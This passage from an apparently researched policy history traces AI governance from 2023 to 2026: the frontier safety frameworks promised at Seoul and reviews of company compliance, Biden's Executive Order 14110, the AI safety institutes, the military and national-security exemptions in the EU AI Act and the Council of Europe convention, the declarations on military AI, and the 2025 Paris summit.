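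Under the promise, a company first sets a threshold, such as the point where a model could help somebody with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a similar threshold, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company tests the model before release and, where appropriate, during training. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and judges how much risk remains. It may continue only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company must "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

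Companies make separate promises about developing and deploying models because an unreleased model can also do harm. A thief may copy its weights, or the model may misbehave on the company's own computers. OpenAI therefore has two capability levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. If it reaches "Critical", which includes the ability to help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

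The companies were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. They also agreed to test their models for severe threats, protect unreleased weights against theft and report publicly what their models could and could not do. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They could also change their approach if they published their reasons.

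This left each company to set its own threshold, assess its own model against that threshold and decide whether its safeguards were adequate, and no government undertook to check any of this. A company could comply with the text by setting a very high threshold, although it would have had to defend that choice in public.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of domestic safety commitments, promising to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these commitments strikingly similar to the Seoul ones. MLex (2025) reported that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments shortly before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and Magic.

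### What reviewers found

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns on corporate promises, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. This was a demanding test, because a company that published a framework could fail by omitting one element. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

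Counting only published frameworks gives a more favourable result. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories, though xAI's was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on devices. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had also published a framework, and METR had recorded each framework's provisions on stopping. The following breakdown sorts the twenty signatories by those records.

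| Position in December 2025 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia | 2 |
| Framework with neither | Cohere | 1 |
| A different document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
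| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

Twelve of the twenty companies kept their basic promise, and six wrote down both parts of the stopping promise. The result is better than the count suggests because the six include most of the leading American developers. But a written condition can still be weak, and METR recorded only whether one existed.

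Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the wording of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that the criteria are deliberately strict for such a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing pausing. The team works for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which the team ranked third.

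A company may do more or less than its published policies say, so a low score doesn't prove that its practices are careless. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised to share such results. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

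Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had also loosened its text. An earlier version set one threshold at AI research running at, for example, twice its recent pace. The later version replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating" and let the company weigh a model's added risk against what competitors had already released. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified its changes, which seems inconsistent with the Seoul promise to publish reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause and explained why at length. That met the duty to explain. The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach to their commitments, but it is doubtful whether this covers giving up a central part of them.

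The latest full review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but an outside panel of seven experts assigned the grades. Anthropic and Meta said in a survey that they had largely put their frameworks into practice, while Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were still doing so. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published nothing two years after signing. The review also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

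Those conditions resemble the Stag Hunt, with companies in place of states. The rivals are other developers, and the conditions do not involve military customers. On this evidence, commercial competition explains the weakening of the companies' promises better than military demand does, although a company that relaxed a safety rule to please the Pentagon would have little reason to say so publicly.

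Legislators have since given some of the frameworks legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

### The institutes and the science report

Governments set up AI safety institutes because they had little independent knowledge of what frontier models could do. Britain launched its institute at Bletchley. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American one in London on the day the summit opened, and the administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Neither institute could force a developer to hand over a model.

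Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British institute pre-release access. When asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

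Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and later published their findings. These tests were the most concrete result of the summits, and they came from agreements that either side could end. Both institutes were renamed in 2025.

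At Seoul the ten countries and the EU agreed to link such bodies in a network. They spoke of sharing information about models, monitoring accidents and developing tests together, but qualified each of these with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul Declaration. Germany and Italy had signed it but were not members.

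Sunak's government also used Bletchley to commission a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, a minister told the UK Parliament. It became the International AI Safety Report, with an interim version published just before Seoul and the first full edition in January 2025. Independent experts, advised by a panel of government nominees, write the report, which summarises the evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations. This allows governments with opposing policies to sponsor it, but also to ignore it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) noted that twelve companies had published frameworks but that implementation could be mixed.

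### Executive Order 14110

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). None of the summit's signatories had promised to require such reports. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

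A cluster of 25,000 advanced chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice, would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in about 116 days. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. The general rule was therefore meant for the next generation of models. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full capacity would pass the model threshold in under twelve days.

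Counting operations is practical because a company knows roughly how many it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But the count is a crude measure of danger. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and the lower threshold for biology reflects the possibility that a small specialised model is riskier than a large general one. Biden made the figures provisional and told the Commerce Department to update them.

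Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets presidents prioritise military orders and find out what industry can produce. His administration used the second power to obtain safety information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Because it was relying on a defence law, the department had to justify the rule partly on military grounds, citing the need to know whether the defence industry could obtain reliable models.

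Republicans objected that this used the Act too broadly, and in March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The order's reporting rule required companies to disclose bad test results but did not allow officials to stop a release.

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas. Trump repealed it when he returned to office, before the Commerce Department had finalized its reporting rule. The stated reasons were economic and partisan, which is evidence that the change of government caused the repeal. The Pentagon had no obvious reason to want the reporting stopped, since the information went to the federal government.

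### Money for computing

The governments that signed these texts kept supporting the industry. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers recognised that their role was "not only to prioritize financial investment" and research but also to consider legal frameworks. They took the investment for granted. In his order, Biden also told the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot giving researchers access to computing power, and told other agencies to ease visas for AI specialists.

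Six weeks before it hosted the Seoul summit, South Korea announced about 9.4 trillion won (some $7 billion) of AI investment up to 2027. In the same month, Canada promised C$2 billion for AI computing and C$50 million for a safety institute. That forty-to-one ratio overstates the difference in priority, because chips cost far more than researchers, but it does show that safety was added to industrial policy and did not compete with it for money on equal terms.

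Britain tripled its fund for AI research computers to £300 million as the Bletchley summit opened. At the time of the Seoul summit, it also named ten finalists for the Manchester Prize, which rewards AI that serves the public, and gave each £100,000, according to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit*. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the safety institute, but within a month it shelved £1.3 billion of the previous government's computing plans, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had never set the money aside.

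## 2023–2024: how military and security uses were exempted

The Bletchley and Seoul texts were not legally binding, so their drafters had little reason to argue over exemptions for military and intelligence uses. In the same months, European negotiators were finishing two binding instruments, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Governments made sure that neither would restrict their armed forces and that both left their intelligence services wide freedom. They dealt with military AI in separate declarations, nearly all of them voluntary.

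### The wording of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties were to take effect later, in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, puts strict conditions on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

Article 2(3) of the Act leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the text, the Act also does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on how a system is used, because it holds only "where and in so far" as the purpose is exclusively of this kind. An army can therefore use an ordinary commercial system for these purposes, with or without changes, without any obligations under the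 Act. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

Earlier drafts were vaguer. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, complained in ECNL (2022) that a compromise text from Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, left it unclear whether the exemption covered activities such as peacekeeping, or a company that built a military system without an order from a ministry. The final wording covers such a company if it markets the system only for military purposes.

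The legislators explain the exemptions in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A recital explains the purpose of a law, and judges use it to interpret the articles, but it cannot create a duty by itself. The legislators rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of the member states. For military uses, they also cite the special position of defence policy in the treaty and call public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

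### Who asked for the exemption

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded military purposes but did not mention national security. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), member states then insisted on keeping all security, intelligence and defence applications out of the law.

Among the member states, France pressed hardest for the exemption, according to minutes of their ambassadors' meetings obtained for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. An unnamed source in the European Parliament called the dispute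 one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and said that Parliament's side had lost.

The ambassadors' arguments were mostly about cameras in public places, facial recognition and border control, and hardly about weapons or frontier models. Police forces and intelligence services therefore had more to gain from the wider exemption than the armed forces, whose work the Commission had excluded from the Act from the start. In November 2023 the French delegation also warned that companies might move abroad if the Act did not allow wider use of such technologies.

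The treaty gave these governments a real legal argument for an exemption, but probably not for one this wide. In 2020, in a case brought by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that the national-security exception covers only what the state does itself. When a government requires private companies to help, for example by storing their customers' data, EU law applies. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argued in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" conflicts with this ruling, and that the court's reading of the treaties outranks the Act. Until somebody brings a case, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the exemption. EU data-protection law still applies when a security service works with personal data that private companies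 collected.

### A model sold to the public and to an army

Suppose the developer of Alder, the imaginary American model that finds software flaws, sells it to the public throughout the EU. The developer also supplies it to a member state's army, which uses it to sort drone footage and suggest targets. The table shows who would have which duties under the Act once all of them apply.

| What happens to Alder | Developer's duties | User's duties |
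|---|---|---|
| The public buys it | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data; for the largest models, also risk tests and incident reports | Few for drafting letters, many for ranking job applicants |
| The army uses the same product | Unchanged | None for the army |
| The developer makes a version for the army alone | None for that system; less clear for the model underneath | None for the army |
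| The police borrow the army's version | Unclear, since it never offered the system to the police | The police must make their use comply |
| The developer sells the army's version to the police as well | It must make the version comply | The police follow the rules for their use; the army still owes nothing |

Under recital 24, a developer that offers a system for both civilian and military purposes must still comply with the Act. The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for companies that build products on the model, according to a summary of the Act by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency.

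The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and low enough to cover a model on the scale of GPT-4. The developer then has heavier duties to test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The exemption removes less for frontier AI than it appears to, because the leading models are on general sale.

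The version made only for the army is harder to classify. Article 2(3) excludes AI "systems", but the duties above apply to "models", which the Act treats separately. A regulator could argue that the underlying model remains covered, and the developer could reply that national security is outside EU law. If both versions share one base model, the developer will already have tested it for the public market. But those tests would not show how often the army's version mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, and no civilian regulator may ask for that error rate.

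Vogiatzoglou expects companies that supply both markets to need at least two products, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Companies may make two, but they don't have to, because an army can also buy the compliant one. She herself doubts that a separate product for security agencies would be profitable.

Under recital 24, even temporary civilian or humanitarian use brings a military system within the Act, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply, unless it already does. This would apply if the army lent its version to the police for a week to find people stranded by a flood. If the police then kept it to watch demonstrations, the stricter rules on law enforcement would apply, including the limits on identifying faces in a crowd.

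The police may find this hard because the developer holds the technical records, some of which may be classified, and built the system without expecting civilian inspection. The government can also avoid the requirement by declaring that the demonstration threatens national security. EU judges have defined national and public security in similar terms, and distinguish them mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. Nobody can apply that test in advance, when the system goes on sale.

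### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention's security and defence exemptions are in two paragraphs of Article 3 and have different effects (Council of Europe, 2024).

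Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The paragraph also records an "understanding" that such activities will respect international law, including human-rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters took that wording from the organisation's founding statute, which keeps defence out of all its work. They added that other international law continues to apply to military AI.

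Alder would remain partly covered. According to the explanatory report, the convention still applies to dual-use systems as far as their intended purposes are unrelated to national security, and it also applies to ordinary policing. But Article 3(3) excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore doesn't cover much of the pre-release work on models that concerns safety researchers, whether or not a military is involved.

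Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) called Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", but quoted it as covering "national interests", which would be far wider than the treaty's "national security interests". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had wanted to exempt security and defence activities only where they were necessary and in line with human-rights law. Negotiators accepted part of this for national security but none of it for defence.

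According to Hoxtell, the European Commission could not accept national security within the treaty because the member states had given it no mandate to do so. American officials argued for including it, despite their country's obvious military interest in an exemption. They reasoned that a treaty covering security services would keep out governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, unless those governments accepted its limits. The United States eventually gave way. Hoxtell relies on interviews with participants, who may have had reasons to present their own side well, and there are no published minutes to check them against.

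The Americans were much firmer about companies, refusing to accept binding obligations on the private sector except for firms acting on behalf of public bodies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported them, and the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* adds Israel to that group. Under the final text, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles to private developers or take "other appropriate measures". For a company that builds frontier models, this choice matters more than the defence exemption. If Hoxtell's sources are right, the United States, despite being the world's largest military power, was negotiating to protect the freedom of its companies and of Congress, while European governments protected their security services.

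Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, the United States and the EU signed the convention first. Hoxtell lists seven more signatories by September 2025: Montenegro, Liechtenstein, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay. China and Russia were not among the signatories. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. When the European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU conclude the treaty, it described national security and defence as excluded.

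### A separate track for military AI

Governments that exempted military uses from civilian AI laws still discussed military AI elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States promoted its own declaration.

| Text | Who supported it | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 governments, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia |
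| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, November 2023 | 58 states by November 2024, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 governments, including the United States and Britain | China attended but did not endorse it; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | The United States alone | Not open to others |
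| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | The United States and China | The other nuclear-armed states |

The Hague text was short and general. It invited governments to develop national strategies for responsible military AI and affirmed that humans remain responsible for its use. The Seoul text was more practical, covering legal reviews, risk assessment, testing, and keeping AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. Neither text set up inspections. China's change of position suggests that agreement became harder as the promises became more specific, but Beijing did not fully explain the change in public. The series continued in A Coruña in 2026.

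The American declaration is closer to a set of working instructions. States that endorse it agree to review weapons for compliance with the law of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators not to trust a machine's output too readily, and test systems throughout their service. They also promise safeguards to detect unintended behaviour and to switch off a system that goes wrong. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so the United States had to change little to endorse the declaration. It also gave allies with no comparable directive a template. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance.

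The declaration, as the United States first proposed it in February 2023, included a promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions. The version launched that November omitted this promise. The United States, Britain and France had already made such a promise in 2022, so the omission did not change their stated policies, but governments could now endorse the declaration without accepting that limit.

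President Biden and President Xi discussed the subject in Lima on 16 November 2024. In separate accounts of the meeting, both governments affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time China had joined the United States in saying so. The commitment covers only the decision to launch, and leaves open how far AI may shape what leaders see beforehand, such as a warning of incoming missiles or a list of possible responses. Neither side offered a way to check the other's compliance, and Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not involved.

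Memorandum 25 had more force within the US government. Biden's 2023 order on AI had led to rules for civilian agencies that left out national-security systems, and the order called for a separate memorandum on those systems. Biden signed it, as Memorandum 25, on 24 October 2024. He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster, and an accompanying framework limited how they could use it.

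The framework forbade agencies to use AI to do any of the following:

- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, or work out religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
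- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports that rest solely on AI output without a warning to the reader;
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Several of these bans covered only uses that "unlawfully" caused harm or were restricted by similar wording, so they added little to existing law. The rule on casualty estimates allowed the practice, subject to conditions. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess risks, test systems and train staff, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive those requirements when they would seriously impede critical operations. Outsiders could not enforce the framework in court.

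The memorandum also gave security agencies a larger role in civilian safety work. It made the American AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for voluntary tests of frontier models and directed it to try to test at least two before release. The memorandum directed the NSA to develop the ability to run classified tests of how models could be used in cyberattacks. In 2024, at least, American officials treated military adoption and public safety testing as parts of one policy. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

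### Should armies be exempt?

Secrecy is the most practical argument for exemption. Developers of many high-risk systems must describe them to regulators and enter them in an EU database. An army that did the same could reveal to an enemy what its systems do and where they fail. This is a good reason to use different procedures for military systems, but not to exempt them from all procedures. The AI Act already lets police forces register sensitive systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see, and a supervisor with security clearance could inspect military systems with similar confidentiality.

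Recital 24 relies on the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians whatever software an army uses. These laws are a better guide to targeting than rules written for banks and employers, but they apply in armed conflict and have little bearing on an intelligence agency that analyses its own citizens' messages in peacetime. The relevant law there is human-rights law. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) pointed out that human-rights treaties let states restrict rights for national security only where the law clearly provides for the restriction and it is necessary and proportionate. A security service exempt from the AI Act therefore still has legal limits, but it avoids the Act's testing, record-keeping and outside supervision, which would help somebody discover a breach of those limits.

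Sovereignty is a strong argument for exempting national security in the EU, whose members never handed over their security powers, but a weaker one in the Council of Europe. Vogiatzoglou notes that the Council's main human-rights treaty does not exclude national security, so its members' intelligence services were already answerable under international law before anyone drafted rules on AI.

Critics mainly object that the uses with the gravest consequences are not independently tested. The Act will require a company to document software it sells in the EU for ranking job applicants, but not a system it sells to an EU government for suggesting bombing targets. National reviews of such systems may be rigorous, but outsiders usually cannot verify this.

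Critics also fear that governments will define national security too broadly. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, cite a Spanish program that helped decide who qualified for cheaper electricity. A civil-society group asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused, partly on grounds of national security. Spain's Supreme Court ordered disclosure only in 2025. Serbia made the same claim about an algorithm for social benefits. Neither government was using the AI Act, which did not yet apply, and Serbia is not in the EU. Still, officials who call a welfare program a security matter may do so more readily for border cameras. Prabu and Wisniak work for the group that campaigned against the exemptions, and they acknowledge that secrecy makes actual uses hard to identify. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer whom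 Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights.

Defence specialists, by contrast, complain that exemptions do not protect defence enough. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cheverton (2025) calls the boundaries of such carve-outs porous at best. Armies buy tools built on commercial models, so a rule that changes those models or drives a supplier out of a market also changes what armies can buy. Limits on AI in policing could shrink the market for surveillance tools and make them more expensive for intelligence agencies. A registry of civilian models might help an enemy who knows which of them a military tool is built on. Privacy and copyright laws could reduce the data available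 for training, and differences between national rules could make it harder for allies to share data.

Cheverton presents these mainly as possibilities and does not measure how often they have occurred. PrimerAI, which sells AI software to defence and intelligence agencies, sponsored the report. She advises the defence community to take part in debates on civilian regulation instead of relying on carve-outs, and also to support common technical standards and adopt civilian safety tools. A defence ministry that has won an exemption may therefore still have reasons to lobby over civilian rules, including some reasons to want stronger testing.

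## 2025: the Paris summit and the move from safety to security

The third intergovernmental AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's safety order. France, which chaired it with India, called it the AI Action Summit, and participants came from more than 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract investment, announcing private pledges of almost €110 billion for AI in France. He said that Europe was "too slow" for investors and asked the EU to simplify its rules. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the summit a successful fundraiser at which Macron offered a "third way" in AI governance, beyond American or Chinese leadership.

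### A statement without catastrophic risk

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The governments that signed it repeated little of what they had said at Bletchley, though they did not withdraw any of it.

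| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe harm from the most capable models | Unequal access, jobs, energy use, market concentration |
| Catastrophic harm and loss of control | Both acknowledged as possible | Neither mentioned |
| Cyber and biological risks | Singled out for particular concern | Not mentioned |
| New work | Joint study of frontier risks | A platform for public-interest AI, and observatories for energy and jobs |
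| Military use | Not expressly excluded | Excluded in a footnote |

The statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, took note of the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks of AI to "information integrity" (broadly, the reliability of what people read and hear). The footnote limits the whole statement to "civil applications and use of AI only" and describes this as in line with earlier summits. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada omits the footnote.

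The programme had changed as much as the text. The organisers did not invite Yoshua Bengio to present the first full International AI Safety Report in the official programme, although his team had published it less than two weeks earlier. He discussed it at side events. Companies had no clear opportunity to report on the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of a yearbook on arms and disarmament, describe a divided response. People who had come for commitments on advanced AI felt that governments had downgraded safety, and the Future of Life Institute urged states not to sign. Others, who had long thought the earlier summits focused too much on hypothetical disasters, welcomed the time given to energy consumption, bias and the poor performance of models outside the English-speaking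 world.

*France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes industry and investors looking for business while the other participants seemed to attend an entirely separate summit. On this account, commerce had displaced frontier safety as the main focus without any request from the military.

On the first afternoon, the French defence ministry nevertheless held "Military Talks" on AI at the École Militaire in Paris. *Paris AI Action Summit* (Tilenni, 2025) reports that Sébastien Lecornu, the defence minister, opened the talks by reaffirming that France wanted to be Europe's leading military AI power and one of the top three in the world. Mistral, a French developer of frontier models, and Helsing, a European defence company, also announced that they would work together on battlefield AI. France was therefore pursuing military AI while it weakened the summit's language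 on frontier risk. Nothing in the public record connects the two decisions, and the civilian statement would not have restricted French forces in any case.

### The American and British refusals

The first complete list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French presidency said more countries might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and Bruun and colleagues later counted 62. China, India and all 27 EU members signed. The first list included 22 of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley. The missing six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Britain and the United States.

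Washington gave no immediate reason for not signing the declaration, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, but Vice President JD Vance had in effect given one in his speech to the summit on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, saying he had come to talk about opportunity. He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector just as it's taking off", and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also suspected established companies of asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors.

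Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and warned that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. He used those dangers to argue against partnering with such governments, which most listeners took to mean China. But he argued against regulation on the grounds of growth, jobs, competition and free speech, and did not claim that safety rules would hold back American forces.

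The British refusal was more surprising, because Britain had started the summits. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a government spokesperson, who said that Britain agreed with much of the text but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

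Taken literally, that is a complaint that the statement was too weak. The spokesperson was talking about AI's possible effects on Britain's security and did not ask for more freedom for British forces, which the footnote had not restricted. Some commentators accepted this explanation and saw the refusal as disapproval of the summit's new direction. Others, according to Bruun and colleagues, saw a diplomatic move to stay close to Trump. Downing Street denied following the Americans. The timing leaves room for doubt, since the prime minister's spokesperson at first said on the day only that discussions were continuing.

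### The declaration on AI weapons

Alongside the civilian statement, France promoted a "Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems". *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, an interview published by the Dutch security institute HCSS, gives 26 supporters, "primarily European states". The European Union (2025) counted 27 by the end of February, and France's later submission to the United Nations, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, gives 28.

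| | Civilian statement | Weapons declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 58, later 62 | 26, later 28 |
| EU members | All 27 | Bulgaria, France, Greece, Italy, Malta and Portugal, among others |
| Countries outside Europe | About two dozen, including China, India, Japan and Brazil | Few; Chile is one |
| United States and Britain | Neither | Neither |

At least 32 of the main statement's first 58 signatories therefore did not sign the weapons declaration. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a news analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the United States and Britain also declined to sign a third text, on AI and work. Britain had complained that the main statement did not address national security enough, yet it did not support the only Paris declaration on armed force.

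The weapons declaration commits its supporters to little. As France described it, they promise not to let an autonomous weapon take a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The word "completely" narrows the promise. Suppose an officer sends out a drone, limits it to one valley for one hour, and lets it choose which vehicles to destroy. The drone is not completely outside human control, because a human has set the limits and a commander answers for the result. Such a weapon could probably satisfy both the Paris declaration and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

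In July 2026 French deputies adopted an amendment that added a reference to the declaration to a draft resolution on autonomous weapons. In *Amendement N° AE2*, Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) described the declaration as a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons, which is much broader than the words they quoted. They also argued that the promise still needed to become more precise and have practical effects, and the declaration's wording supports them on that point.

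Since the declaration would have constrained the Pentagon so little, military need is a poor explanation for the American refusal. A United Nations vote later that year supports this. In 2024, when the Pentagon was already interested in autonomous weapons, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on them. In December 2025, under a new president, it voted against the next one, with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while 164 states voted in favour. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new administration, but also to geopolitical tension and objections to the text itself.

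### Two institutes, renamed

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change as ministers gathered for the Munich Security Conference, Europe's main annual meeting on defence. In June Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the two bodies' founding documents with the 2025 announcements.

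| Institute | Task | Original mandate | Mandate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | Weapons and cyberattacks | A priority for testing | Kept, with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a partner |
| British | Loss of human control | A priority for testing | Absent from the announcement's examples, but the work continued |
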